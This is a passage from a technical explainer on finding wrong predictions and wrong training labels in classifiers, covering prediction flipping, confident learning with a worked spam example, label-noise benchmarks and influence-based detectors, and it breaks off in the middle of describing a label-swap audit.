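Accuracy on MNLI and SST-5 rose by only 0.02 to 0.27 points, even though Edisa's precision there was 52 to 62 percent. These datasets have more than two classes, so switching a wrong prediction can produce another wrong one. At a precision of 60 percent, the replacement class has to be correct for two thirds of the wrong predictions to break even. Switching only the low-confidence predictions made fewer correct predictions wrong, but it also fixed fewer errors.

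They also tried a more cautious use of the same flags, having the model give no answer for the flagged datapoints. Accuracy on the remaining datapoints rose in all 27 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 4.0 points for BERT, 4.2 for RoBERTa and 1.2 for ELECTRA. Flipping raised accuracy in 19 of the 27. Withholding an answer, like removing datapoints from a training set, requires much less precision than flipping, but somebody else has to answer the flagged cases.

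### Chest X-rays: a good detector and a worse score

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so it is often the wrong measure in medicine. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem in *CheXbreak*, before Edisa existed. They took ten leading models for reading chest X-rays and trained detectors to predict when a model was wrong about each of five findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs. Each detector used the model's score for that finding and basic facts such as the patient's age and sex. They had 700 examinations labelled by radiologists.

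The detectors ranked mistakes well. Their average AUC was 0.88. A simple confidence baseline, the distance between the model's score and its cut-off, reached 0.75, and the patient facts alone reached 0.60. Chen and colleagues then flipped the predictions most likely to be wrong, and measured the change in F1, a score that runs from 0 to 1 and ignores healthy patients whom the model correctly clears:

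F1 = 2T / (2T + errors),

where T is the number of sick patients the model identifies and "errors" counts both missed patients and false alarms. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the AUC was 0.96 and F1 rose by 0.008. For the other four findings the change was 0.000. A second set of detectors, which used the model's scores for all five findings, had almost the same AUC, but this time the only significant gain was 0.003, for oedema.

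Their worked example shows that flipping the predictions flagged by a good detector can lower F1. Of 50 patients, five have the disease. The model identifies three of them, misses two, and raises ten false alarms, so its F1 is 6/18, or 0.33. A detector with an AUC of 0.984 flags ten predictions, made up of eight false alarms and two correct diagnoses of disease. Flipping all ten raises accuracy from 76 to 88 percent. But the model now identifies only one sick patient, with two false alarms and four misses, and its F1 falls to 2/8, or 0.25.

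Chen and colleagues therefore proposed flipping the flagged predictions only if more than half of them are wrong and, among the flagged patients who have the disease, at least as many predictions are wrong as right. Under these conditions, flipping reduces the number of errors without reducing the number of true positives, so F1 must rise. This guarantee covers only data on which the conditions have been checked, which requires labels. The rule is a reasonable bet for new patients, though F1 did fall in some of Chen and colleagues' random resamples.

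Raising the model's cut-off might have produced some of the small gain for consolidation without a detector. Chen and colleagues chose each model's cut-off to balance the share of sick patients it correctly flags against the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. For a rare disease, that usually means a low cut-off, and many of the predictions just above it will be false alarms. A detector that uses the score as an input can learn to flip these predictions, which has much the same effect as raising the cut-off. The calibration proof doesn't rule out this kind of gain because it assumes a cut-off of one half.

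A more recent test on images found larger gains and the same difficulty. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) trained one detector to find wrong predictions and another to judge whether a mistake crosses a serious boundary, such as the one between benign and malignant. When both detectors flag a prediction, the system changes it to the class with the highest confidence on the other side of the boundary. Accuracy rose from 76.9 to 77.6 percent on 37 breeds of cats and dogs, from 68.4 to 69.2 percent on prostate tissue, and from 79.2 to 83.5 percent on seven types of skin lesion.

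The error detector's precision was 0.62, 0.49 and 0.67 respectively, compared with 0.51, 0.48 and 0.45 for a confidence baseline. The comparison somewhat favors the detector, because the baseline flagged every prediction with below-average confidence, a much larger set.

On skin lesions, mistakes across the benign–malignant boundary fell by 34 percent, from 220 to 145. All of the improvement came from benign lesions that the model had called malignant, which fell from 153 to 75. Malignant lesions that it called benign rose from 67 to 70. These missed cancers are the worse mistake in a clinic, and applying the rule of Chen and colleagues with malignancy as the disease would have revealed the problem. On prostate tissue, missed cancers fell from 136 to 115.

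Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates also trained the same kind of network directly to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, and it was right on 89.4 percent of them. The original seven-class model was right on 85.5 percent when judged only on that distinction, and flipping its predictions raised this to 90.4 percent. Training on the two-way question from the start would therefore have given about four of the five percentage points gained by flipping.

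### What the validation labels cost

Flipping predictions is useful if nobody can retrain the model. *Error correction in multiclass image classification of facial emotion on unbalanced samples* (2025) adds a corrector for classes the original model had not learned. This correction takes much less computing than complete retraining but is generally less effective.

The larger burden is often the labelled data needed to train a detector. A detector usually can't learn from the classifier's training set because, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out, the few mistakes a deep network makes there reveal little about its mistakes on new inputs. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates did train their detectors on the classifier's outputs for its own training images, which needs no extra labels but works only if the classifier still makes enough mistakes on those images.

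Hua and colleagues recommend a validation set at least twice as large as the test set. That means about 2,100 labelled sentences for CoLA, a fifth of the whole collection, to gain nine or ten correct answers. The advice is a little odd, because a model in use has no fixed test set and a detector's precision shouldn't depend on how many new datapoints it has to judge. Hua and colleagues varied the size of the validation set but left each test set as it was, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the ratio from that of the number of labelled examples. The number seems the more likely cause.

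The validation labels used for flipping could also have gone into training the classifier. According to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), any such correction is justified only if training on part of the data and correcting with the rest beats training on all of it. The paper cites benchmark tasks on which splitting the data this way did worse than simpler calibration methods, even when the goal was calibration within groups. Hua and colleagues did not compare flipping with a classifier trained on both the training and validation data, so their gains are over a model trained on less data than was available.

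Edisa was also tested as a way to choose which new examples to add to the training set. Starting from 1 percent of the QNLI training data, BERT learned faster with examples selected by Edisa than with random or low-confidence ones, and the difference was statistically significant between 3,000 and 10,000 examples. By 16,000 examples, low-confidence selection had caught up.

Newer work on slices also aims more at understanding and retraining than at flipping. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) builds its slices only from wrong predictions. This makes the slices easier to explain, but it leaves out how often the model is right on similar inputs, which is needed to decide whether to flip. The paper leaves improving the model for future work. *HiBug2* (2025) describes a case in which fixing an image classifier's performance on white, sitting teddy bears also improved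 it on other slices that shared one of those traits, a benefit that flipping predictions can't provide.

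## How does confidence single out wrong training labels?

Flipping a model's least confident predictions gains nothing, but training examples also come with labels to compare against the predictions. If the model confidently predicts a different class, that is evidence against the label, whereas low confidence alone is not.

Bayes' rule shows the difference. Suppose labellers get a random share η of emails wrong, and a calibrated filter that has not seen an email's label gives it a spam probability p. If the given label is ham, the chance that the label is wrong is

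pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

With 10 percent noise and p = 0.5, the chance that the label is wrong is 10 percent, the same as without the filter. At p = 0.9 it is 50 percent, and at p = 0.99 it is 92 percent. Flipping helps only if this chance is above one half, so the filter's confidence against the label must exceed 1 − η. That threshold is 0.9 with 10 percent noise and rises to 0.95 with 5 percent noise.

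In practice η is unknown, and the filter has learned from the noisy labels. If a tenth of all labels are wrong, a well-calibrated filter gives even the most obvious spam a probability of only 0.9, because one in ten such emails is labelled ham. If error rates differ between classes, so does this maximum, and a single cut-off would be too strict for some classes and too loose for others.

### Confident learning, step by step

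Confident learning, the method of Northcutt and colleagues, sets its cut-offs from the data. It needs only the given labels and the probabilities from any type of classifier.

1. Get out-of-sample probabilities, meaning probabilities from a model that did not train on the datapoint. Northcutt and colleagues split the data into four parts, train on three and predict the fourth, and repeat this until every part has had its turn. This is four-fold cross-validation.
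2. Set a threshold for each class. It is the model's average confidence in that class over the datapoints labelled with it.
3. Assign each datapoint a suspected true class, the one whose threshold its confidence reaches. If it reaches several, take the class with the highest confidence. If it reaches none, leave the datapoint out.
4. Count the datapoints in a table of given labels against suspected classes. Datapoints whose two classes differ are suspected errors.
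5. Scale each row of the table to the number of datapoints with that given label, then divide by the size of the dataset. The result estimates how often each true class receives each label, and hence the noise rate.
6. Choose what to prune, and retrain on the rest. Classes that lost more datapoints get more weight in training.

Here are eight emails with made-up out-of-sample confidences.

| Email | Given label | Confidence in spam | Confidence in ham | Suspected class |
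|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | spam | 0.9 | 0.1 | spam |
| B | spam | 0.8 | 0.2 | spam |
| C | spam | 0.7 | 0.3 | spam |
| D | spam | 0.2 | 0.8 | ham |
| E | ham | 0.1 | 0.9 | ham |
| F | ham | 0.2 | 0.8 | ham |
| G | ham | 0.6 | 0.4 | none |
| H | ham | 0.9 | 0.1 | spam |

The spam threshold is the average of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, which is 0.65. The ham threshold is the average of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, which is 0.55. D reaches the ham threshold and H reaches the spam threshold, so both are suspected errors. The filter also classifies G as spam despite its ham label, but only at 0.6, which is less than it usually gives to emails labelled spam. G reaches neither threshold, so it is not counted.

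| Given label | Suspected spam | Suspected ham | Emails with this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| spam | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| ham | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The ham row adds up to three, but four emails are labelled ham, so the method scales the row up to four and its entries become 1.33 and 2.67. The estimated number of wrong labels is 1 + 1.33 = 2.33, or 29 percent of the eight emails. Of the estimated 4.33 true spam emails, 1.33 are labelled ham, a noise rate of 31 percent. For true ham emails, the rate is 27 percent. Eight emails are far too few for reliable estimates, but the calculation is the same for larger datasets.

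The thresholds also correct for a model's bias towards one class. If the filter's spam probability were 0.1 higher for every email, the spam threshold would rise to 0.75, the ham threshold would fall to 0.45, and the count would stay the same. Trusting the model's predicted class doesn't correct for this bias. If a model is extremely overconfident about one class, it predicts that class for everything, and every datapoint with another label looks wrong.

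Northcutt and colleagues compared five rules for the pruning step:

- Prune every datapoint whose predicted class differs from its label. This simple baseline ignores the thresholds and prunes D, G and H.
- Prune the suspected errors in the count table, D and H.
- For each given label, prune as many datapoints as the estimate calls for, starting with the lowest confidence in that label.
- Do the same for each pair of given label and suspected class, starting with the largest gap between the two confidences. This is called pruning by noise rate.
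- Prune only what the previous two rules both select.

With two classes, the third and fourth rules rank emails identically. Here they both prune D and H, after rounding 1.33 down to one.

### Ranking by loss, confidence or margin

The simpler rankings don't require counting. Ranking by log-loss, highest first, gives the same order as ranking by confidence in the given label, lowest first. H comes first with a loss of 2.3, then D with 1.6 and G with 0.9.

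The margin is the model's confidence in the given label minus its highest confidence in any other class. A strongly negative margin means that the model is much more confident in one particular other class. With two classes, the margin ranks examples in the same order as the loss, but with more classes it can separate confident disagreement with the label from uncertainty. Suppose two photos in a ten-class dataset are both labelled "ship", and the model gives "ship" 0.2 for each. For the first photo it gives "truck" 0.75, and for the second it spreads the remaining 0.8 evenly over the other nine classes. Both photos have a loss of about 1.6, but their margins are −0.55 and +0.11, and only the first is good evidence of a wrong label.

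These rankings don't determine how many labels to flag. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* sets the cut-off at the dataset's noise rate, which is fair for comparing detectors, but the noise rate of a new dataset is unknown. Confident learning mainly adds an estimate of that rate.

### Why the model must not have trained on the datapoint

A filter that copies the label of the most similar training email will predict "ham" for email H with full confidence, because the training email most similar to H is H itself. It would reproduce every wrong label in the training set, so ranking emails by its confidence could not find any of them. Neural networks have much the same problem once they have memorised their labels. A model that has never seen H's label has to rely on similar emails, and if most of those are labelled spam, it will predict spam for H.

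Cross-validation takes time, and each model trains on only part of the data, which makes it a little worse. Li and colleagues needed about 23 minutes on a graphics processor to train a small image model four extra times. Northcutt and colleagues needed about an hour to cross-validate a larger network on CIFAR-10, and then less than a minute to find the errors. A model trained on other data avoids both problems. Northcutt and colleagues used one to search WebVision, a collection of over a million web images in 1,000 classes, in three minutes on a laptop.

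Some detectors use the model's outputs from early in ordinary training, before it memorises the labels, rather than out-of-sample scores. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* found that out-of-sample scores were not consistently better, and that most methods other than confident learning did better without them.

Out-of-sample prediction protects against memorising a single label, but not against a mistake that recurs. If the same newsletter appears forty times in the data, always wrongly labelled spam, every part of the split contains copies, so each model learns the wrong label from the copies it trains on and confidently predicts it for the held-out ones.

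### Gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In the original tests of confident learning, from 2019 to 2021, Northcutt and colleagues added class-dependent errors to the CIFAR-10 training labels, removed the examples each rule flagged, and trained a standard image network on the rest. The table gives accuracy on the unaltered test set, averaged over ten runs, for errors spread over all pairs of classes.

| Training data | 20% noise | 40% noise | 70% noise |
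|---|---|---|---|
| All datapoints | 78.4% | 60.2% | 27.0% |
| Without any that the model disagrees with | 89.6% | 83.9% | 31.5% |
| Without the suspected errors in the count table | 91.1% | 86.7% | 32.4% |
| Pruned by noise rate | 90.7% | 87.1% | 41.0% |

The gains are large, but most come from out-of-sample prediction rather than the thresholds. At both 20 and 40 percent noise, removing every datapoint whose label differed from the model's prediction achieved about 88 percent of the best gain in the table. At 70 percent noise, the choice of rule mattered much more.

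The thresholds made the flagged sets more precise. At 20 percent noise, 56 percent of the labels flagged by the simple rule were wrong, compared with 67 percent for the count table. But the simple rule caught 98 percent of the errors, while the count table caught 86 percent. Either precision is more than enough for removal, but 56 percent is probably too low for automatic relabelling with ten classes.

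ImageNet, which has over a million photos in 1,000 classes, was a harder test because its errors are natural and nobody knows how many there are. Northcutt and colleagues removed between a fifth and all of the flagged images and trained a network from scratch each time. Accuracy was 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points higher than after removing the same number of random images, and 2 to 3.3 points higher on the 20 noisiest classes. Removing about a tenth of the training data could thus still improve a model slightly. They also checked 500 of the flagged images and found a real problem with 58 percent. These problems included photos of several objects and overlapping classes, so the share of plainly wrong labels was lower.

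They reported larger gains on Amazon reviews, where the task was to predict the star rating. Removing flagged reviews raised accuracy from at most 86 percent to about 90 percent. But they estimated that fewer than 4 percent of the original ratings were wrong, so they built a noisier training set of a million reviews by deliberately including 244,000 that confident learning had already flagged. Because the method had flagged those reviews before, the result is weak evidence about ordinary reviews. Some flags were also mistakes, made when the classifier was confident but wrong. It looked only at words and short phrases, so it handled sarcasm badly, and one of its top suspects was "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b."

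### Spending a fixed budget on the highest losses

People who recheck a label could label a new example instead. Chen, Yu and Bowman measured this trade-off in *Clean or Annotate* (2021) with a budget of 12,000 annotations.

They labelled 10,000 texts once each and trained a model on them, stopping when its score on separate data had not improved for three passes. This was meant to stop training after the model had learned the general pattern but before it memorised the errors. They then got two more labels for each of the 1,000 texts with the highest loss, used the majority label of the three, and continued training on the updated data. They simulated the annotators by drawing from the several labels that each dataset already had for every text.

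The alternatives were to label 12,000 texts once, or 4,000 texts three times with a majority vote. The comparison also included four methods that train on 12,000 single labels and correct for noise during training. The best of these adds a network layer that learns which classes the labellers confuse. The last column is an upper bound that uses the datasets' own final labels for 12,000 texts, which cost more than the budget. Scores are averages over two or three models of very different sizes.

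| Task | 12,000 texts once | 4,000 texts three times | Best noise correction | Relabel highest losses | 12,000 final labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.8 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.2 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 61.1 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Question answering | 28.6 | 26.9 | not applicable | 29.2 | 30.1 |

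Labelling everything three times was the worst choice on every task. Relabelling the examples with the highest losses beat labelling everything once by 0.1 to 0.7 points, and on sentiment it matched the upper bound. The spread between runs was about 0.5 points on the first two tasks, 1.5 on sentiment and 4.5 on question answering, so no single gain is convincing, though all four were positive. Even 12,000 final labels improved the scores by only 0.5 to 1.5 points, so there was little room for improvement.

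The control with random texts is better evidence. For the medium-sized model, relabelling 1,000 random texts instead of the 1,000 with the highest losses lowered the score on all four tasks by 0.5 to 1.6 points, to below the score from labelling 12,000 texts once. Rechecking random labels was therefore a worse use of annotations than labelling more texts, and ranking by loss made up for the 2,000 texts left unlabelled. On the sentiment task, 57 percent of the labels selected by loss were wrong. Many were "mixed" labels on plainly neutral sentences such as "I went on June 4th around 10:30".

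The 10,000–1,000 split was a guess. When Chen, Yu and Bowman tried other splits, labelling 8,000 texts and rechecking 2,000 worked best. But on a version of the sentiment data with random errors added, relabelling the texts with the highest losses scored 56.5, compared with 56.6 for labelling everything once.

### Adding a measure of uncertainty

A network can assign a high probability to a class even when small changes to the network would change its answer. In *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification*, Jakubik, Voessing and colleagues (2025) tried to exclude such cases from confident learning's count.

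Their method runs the network five times on each image, each time with a random selection of its units switched off, and averages the five sets of probabilities. This is called Monte Carlo dropout. It then calculates the entropy of the average,

H = −Σ p ln p,

summed over the classes. The entropy is zero if one class has all the probability and highest if all classes are equally likely. Each class gets an entropy threshold, the average entropy of the images labelled with it. An image now counts as a suspected error only if it reaches the confidence threshold for another class and its entropy is no higher than that class's entropy threshold.

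Jakubik and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some examples as similar classes, such as cats as dogs, and removed whatever the detectors flagged. The baseline was confident learning with pruning by noise rate. The table shows their results at 10 percent noise. The last column applies the rule of thumb N(1 − 2η)² to their figures.

| Dataset | Training data | Images removed | Precision | Test accuracy | Worth in clean labels |
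|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes, 50,000 images) | all | 0 | – | 84.3% | 32,000 |
| | confident learning | 10,754 | 41% | 90.2% | 37,000 |
| | with uncertainty | 6,680 | 63% | 91.1% | 40,100 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes, 50,000 images) | all | 0 | – | 66.3% | 32,000 |
| | confident learning | 18,544 | 25% | 66.1% | 29,600 |
| | with uncertainty | 12,218 | 33% | 69.3% | 33,900 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes, 100,000 images) | all | 0 | – | 59.8% | 64,000 |
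| | confident learning | 35,040 | 24% | 56.0% | 58,800 |
| | with uncertainty | 26,587 | 30% | 57.2% | 65,100 |

The uncertainty measure raised precision on all three datasets and always gave higher accuracy than plain confident learning. On a fourth dataset, of handwritten digits, accuracy stayed at about 99 percent no matter what data was removed.

On Tiny-ImageNet, however, every version made the model worse. Confident learning removed 35,040 images, more than 26,000 of them correctly labelled, to get rid of about 8,400 errors. The rule of thumb correctly predicts whether accuracy rises or falls in five of the six cases. The exception is the uncertainty version on Tiny-ImageNet, which the rule predicted would help slightly but which lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. This is probably because the errors there did hardly any damage. Without any removal, accuracy was 59.8 percent at 5 percent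 noise and 60.2 percent at 20 percent noise, so there was no lost accuracy to recover.

Precision also fell as the data got cleaner, as Bayes' rule suggests. For plain confident learning on CIFAR-10, precision was 48 percent at 20 percent noise, 41 percent at 10 percent noise and 34 percent at 5 percent noise. Jakubik and colleagues point out that most real datasets are at the low end of this noise range.

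### Where the assumptions fail

Northcutt and colleagues prove that confident learning finds all the wrong labels and no others under three conditions. The chance of a labelling error must depend only on the true class. Examples of each class must receive that class's label at a higher rate than examples of any other class do, so spam is labelled spam more often than ham is. The model's probabilities can be off, but not by enough to land on the wrong side of a threshold. In an example from MIT's *Advanced Confident Learning* (2024), a lecture on the method, the ideal confidence is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.6, so the model's confidence can be a third too low without changing the count.

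Errors that depend on the input break the first condition. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) simulated labelling errors ten times. Class-dependent errors were spread evenly across the items in a class, but errors produced with a language model repeatedly fell on the same items, and classifiers were less certain about those items.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) measured how much this can matter with real errors. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Larson and Leach reviewed every page and found that 11.8 percent of the labels in the 40,000-page test set were wrong or doubtful. They then ran confident learning with eleven models trained only on the training set.

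The thresholded method estimated that 2.0 to 6.0 percent of the labels were wrong, but it found only 10.5 to 22.8 percent of the errors. Between 40 and 57 percent of its flags were correct. The most accurate model found the fewest errors. Flagging every label the model disagreed with, without thresholds, found 23.5 to 38.4 percent of the errors with similar precision.

The likely reason is that the errors are consistent. Of the 3,878 pages that the review moved out of "letter", 3,253 were memos. If thousands of memos carry the label "letter", a good model learns to call such memos letters, and it then reproduces the wrong labels on pages it has never seen. The dataset probably makes this easier, because about 35 percent of the test pages have a near-copy in the training set and most pages have an identification code that helps to predict the archive's label, even when that label is wrong.

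Rare classes cause a different problem because their thresholds are calculated from few labels, many of which may be wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 emails are spam, and labellers mark 2 percent of the ham as spam but never the reverse. The spam label then covers 100 spam emails and 198 ham emails. Even if the filter gives real spam a spam probability of 0.98 and most ham one near 0, the spam threshold is only about 0.33. A correctly labelled ham email with a spam probability of 0.4 is above this threshold, and its ham probability of 0.6 is below the very high ham threshold, so the count table lists it as suspected spam even though the filter predicts ham. If this happens to 1 percent of the 9,702 emails labelled ham, the method flags 97 of them, all correctly labelled.

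Benchmarks suggest that this kind of over-pruning happens in practice. In *AQuA* (2023), a comparison of label-cleaning methods, confident learning removed 57 percent of the training datapoints on average and changed the share of the rarest class by 4.7 percentage points, more than any other method did. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) also lists class imbalance among the factors that affect a detector's success.

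Ambiguous items violate the most basic assumption, that every datapoint has one true label. The largest entries in ImageNet's count table include 645 images labelled "projectile" that the model classified as missiles, and 410 labelled "corn" that it classified as ears of corn. A missile is a projectile, so neither label is wrong, and moving images from one class to the other would not fix anything. For test sets, the MIT lecture recommends dropping an item if reviewers find that both labels fit or that neither does, or if they cannot agree.

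Some suspect examples have no correct label to switch to. Of the 4,719 pages with wrong or doubtful labels in the RVL-CDIP test set, Larson and Leach could assign a correct category to only 1,166. Even perfect detection and relabelling would have fixed only about a quarter of these pages, and the rest could only be removed.

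## Do other detectors find wrong labels better than confidence does?

Once a model has memorised its wrong labels, it gives them high confidence, so ranking by confidence stops working. Other detectors are designed to avoid this problem by using the labels of similar datapoints, the course of training, or the effect of each datapoint on the model's parameters. Most of them beat the confidence of a finished model. Confidence measured early in training, or on datapoints the model did not train on, is much harder to beat.

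### The labels of the nearest neighbours

The detector in the ten-email example counted how many of an email's nearest neighbours shared its label. This kind of detector needs only the data and a sensible measure of distance. Distance is hard to measure sensibly between photos, because two pictures of the same cat may differ in every pixel. Detectors therefore usually compare features, the numbers a network computes from an image just before it chooses a class.

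Li and colleagues tested a version that flags an image's label if more than half of the image's ten nearest neighbours have a different label. It worked early in training at moderate noise rates, but not at high ones. With 58 percent random errors in CIFAR-10, even a correctly labelled cat whose ten nearest neighbours are all cats has only about four neighbours labelled "cat". After two epochs (passes over the training data), the vote flagged 85 percent of the images.

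Memorisation also makes the distances between features less reliable. As a network fits a wrong label, it moves the image's features away from those of the true class, so the neighbours' labels no longer differ from the wrong one. After 40 epochs, the neighbour vote had a mean AUC of 0.73 over 22 noisy settings, the lowest of the six scores that used only the finished model. Some methods take features from a network that never trained on the suspect labels, which could avoid this problem, but neither Li and colleagues nor *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* tested them.

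### The course of training

Networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones. *MisDetect* (Deng, Chai and colleagues, 2024) explains that correctly labelled datapoints share regular patterns, so together they dominate each training step. In its example, two golden drinks each contain 4 percent alcohol, but one is labelled beer and the other is wrongly labelled liquor. Once the model has learned what beers look like, its loss is small on the first drink and large on the second.

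It is hard to choose the epoch at which to measure the loss. At the start of training, the loss is high on everything, including correctly labelled but unusual datapoints, and by the end it is low on everything. Averaging over all epochs avoids the choice. Suppose a model's confidence in a wrong label goes from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.95 over four epochs, while its confidence in a correct label on a difficult email goes from 0.4 to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95. The two are equal at the last epoch, but their averages are 0.46 and 0.74.

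Dataset cartography uses this average confidence in the given label. Area under the margin instead averages the difference between the network's raw score for the given class and its highest raw score for any other class. The network converts these raw scores, or logits, into confidences. Both methods need only one ordinary training run, but the outputs must be recorded during that run.

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* compared these methods with many others in 17 settings: six with planted errors in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, four with real errors in photo collections, and seven with planted errors in tables of numbers. Every method flagged as many labels as were wrong, and its score was the share of wrong labels it missed. Because the two counts are equal, a detector that misses 35 percent of the wrong labels is also mistaken in 35 percent of its flags, a precision of 65 percent.

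The table gives the percentage missed in seven of the settings. "One-way errors" means all the errors in a class go to the same other class. The fourth score, which the benchmark introduces, averages the confidences over all epochs and then takes the margin on a logarithmic scale. The last column shows confident learning with held-out predictions and pruning by noise rate.

| Data and noise rate | Loss, last epoch | Dataset cartography | Area under the margin | Margin of averaged confidences | Confident learning |
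|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random errors, 20% | 9.0 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 7.2 | 15.0 |
| CIFAR-10, one-way errors, 20% | 13.3 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 6.1 | 23.8 |
| CIFAR-100, one-way errors, 20% | 49.3 | 41.4 | 22.2 | 17.7 | 37.7 |
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote, 9% | 33.9 | 25.2 | 23.9 | 23.4 | 41.6 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst, 40% | 15.8 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 12.6 | 20.5 |
| Clothing1M (clothes), 38% | 32.3 | 31.6 | 29.1 | 28.4 | 38.3 |
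| Food-101N (dishes), 19% | 43.8 | 33.1 | 37.7 | 35.1 | 60.1 |

The margin of averaged confidences was best or close to best in most settings, though no method was best in all of them. Using the margin instead of the loss mattered most for one-way errors, where one other class competes strongly with the wrong label, and made little difference for random errors.

Confident learning did worse than the loss at the last epoch in six of the seven rows. Part of the reason could be that it normally chooses its own cut-off, but here it had to flag a fixed number of labels. But the winning score still missed fewer errors when it flagged only as many labels as confident learning had chosen to flag. It missed 31 percent of the errors against 42 percent for confident learning on the majority-vote labels, and 27 percent against 52 percent on the food photos.

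Most of these models had not memorised much, because training stopped when accuracy on a validation set peaked. The exceptions were the models trained on three of the tabular datasets. On one of these datasets, which covers human activities, the margin at the last epoch missed 32 percent of the errors. Using held-out predictions instead reduced that to 26 percent, and averaging the margin over the epochs reduced it to 8 percent. Averaging also took less computation, because the held-out predictions required training extra models.

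The benchmark assumes perfect relabelling on the grounds that relabelling errors would affect all detectors in proportion and leave their ranking unchanged. That holds if the errors are independent of the detector. It is doubtful when the same model both flags a label and proposes the new one, because the model is likely to choose badly on the inputs it flagged by mistake. The precision figures are still useful for judging automatic relabelling. On CIFAR-100 with one-way errors, the loss at the last epoch has a precision of 51 percent, which is below the 58 percent threshold that applies when nearly three quarters of the new labels are right. The averaged margin, at 82 percent, is well above it.

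### Influence on the model

Influence detectors start from the gradient, a list that gives, for each parameter of the model, how fast the loss on a datapoint would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used gradients to estimate what would happen to a model if one training datapoint were missing, without retraining it. The influence of a training datapoint z on the loss at another datapoint t is

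I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

∇L(z) and ∇L(t) are the gradients of the loss on the datapoints z and t. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss rises as the parameters move away from their fitted values. I(z, t) is the rate at which the loss on t changes as z gets more weight in training. Removing z from a training set of n datapoints takes away a weight of 1/n, so the loss on t changes by about −I(z, t)/n.

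If z and t are the same datapoint, the result is called self-influence. It estimates how much worse the model would predict a label if it had not trained on it, which is close to what cross-validation measures directly. For logistic regression, which gives every word in an email a weight and adds the weights up, the size of the self-influence is

(1 − p)² · xᵀH⁻¹x,

where p is the model's confidence in the given label and x is the list of word counts. The first factor is ordinary lack of confidence. The second is large for emails with unusual words, because few other emails help to determine the weights of those words. Two emails with the same confidence have the same loss, but the one with rarer words has the higher self-influence.

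Koh and Liang compared ways of finding wrong labels in 4,147 training emails from Enron, using logistic regression. They flipped a random 10 percent of the labels, then simulated a person who checked emails one at a time and corrected the flipped ones. Checking in order of self-influence found the flipped labels and restored accuracy on 1,035 test emails sooner than checking in order of loss. Random order was worst. The result held over 40 repeats with different flips. However, the errors were random, the simulated checker never made a mistake, and the model was far simpler than a modern network.

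Influence on other datapoints can also identify wrong labels, if there are trustworthy test labels. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, took images of handwritten fours and nines and relabelled 20 percent of the nines as fours. They averaged each training image's influence over the test images the model got wrong. At one cut-off, they flagged almost 90 percent of the relabelled images and 0.4 percent of the others, which works out at a precision of about 96 percent. On chest X-rays, the wrongly labelled images also tended to have higher influence.

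The Hessian is the main obstacle for larger models. For a network with 11 million parameters, it would have 121 trillion entries. Jørgensen and colleagues computed it only for the last layer of their X-ray network, and they cite work showing that a common approximation becomes unreliable as networks grow.

TracIn leaves out the Hessian and uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, a datapoint's score is the squared length of its gradient, summed over five checkpoints. This score had a mean AUC of 0.935 over the 22 noisy settings. The same score from the finished model alone reached only 0.827, slightly less than the plain loss at 0.838. The improvement therefore came from the training history rather than from the gradients. Plain loss improved even more when measured early in training, and after two epochs it beat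 TracIn in seven of the eight settings where Li and colleagues report both.

MisDetect, a method by Deng and colleagues, combines early loss with influence. In each round, it trains a model for a few epochs and treats the datapoints with the largest losses as suspects and those with the smallest as probably clean. It then estimates how much each suspect would change a model trained only on the clean group, and removes the suspects with the most influence. This check is meant to spare correct but difficult datapoints. The rounds stop when the spread of the losses indicates that the model is starting to fit wrong labels, and a separate classifier then judges the datapoints that are still uncertain. On 15 datasets, the method's F1 for finding wrong labels, which combines precision with the share of errors found, was on average 14 percent higher than that of Cleanlab, the standard software for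 confident learning, and at most 31 percent higher.

### The label-swap audit

Li and colleagues designed the label-swap audit for cases where nobody kept any checkpoints, such as when a company takes over a trained model and its training data but lacks the means to train it again. The audit ignores the size of each gradient and uses its pattern, meaning which parameters the gradient would change most.

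1. For each datapoint, compute the gradient g of the loss under the given label, using only certain layers near the end of the network. Take the absolute value of every entry and divide by their sum, q = |g| / Σ|g|. The result is the datapoint's gradient allocation.
2. Average the allocations of all datapoints with the same given label. This gives one typical pattern, μ, per class.
3. Compute the datapoint's margin under its label y, leaving the datapoint itself out of its class average:

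   m(y) = cos(q(y), μ_y) − max cos(q(y), μ_c), over all other classes c.

The cosine is 1 if two patterns have the same proportions and 0 if they don't overlap. The method then finds the other class a whose pattern is most similar, and recomputes the allocation and the margin as if a were the label. If m(a) is greater than m(y), it flags the datapoint and proposes a as the new label.

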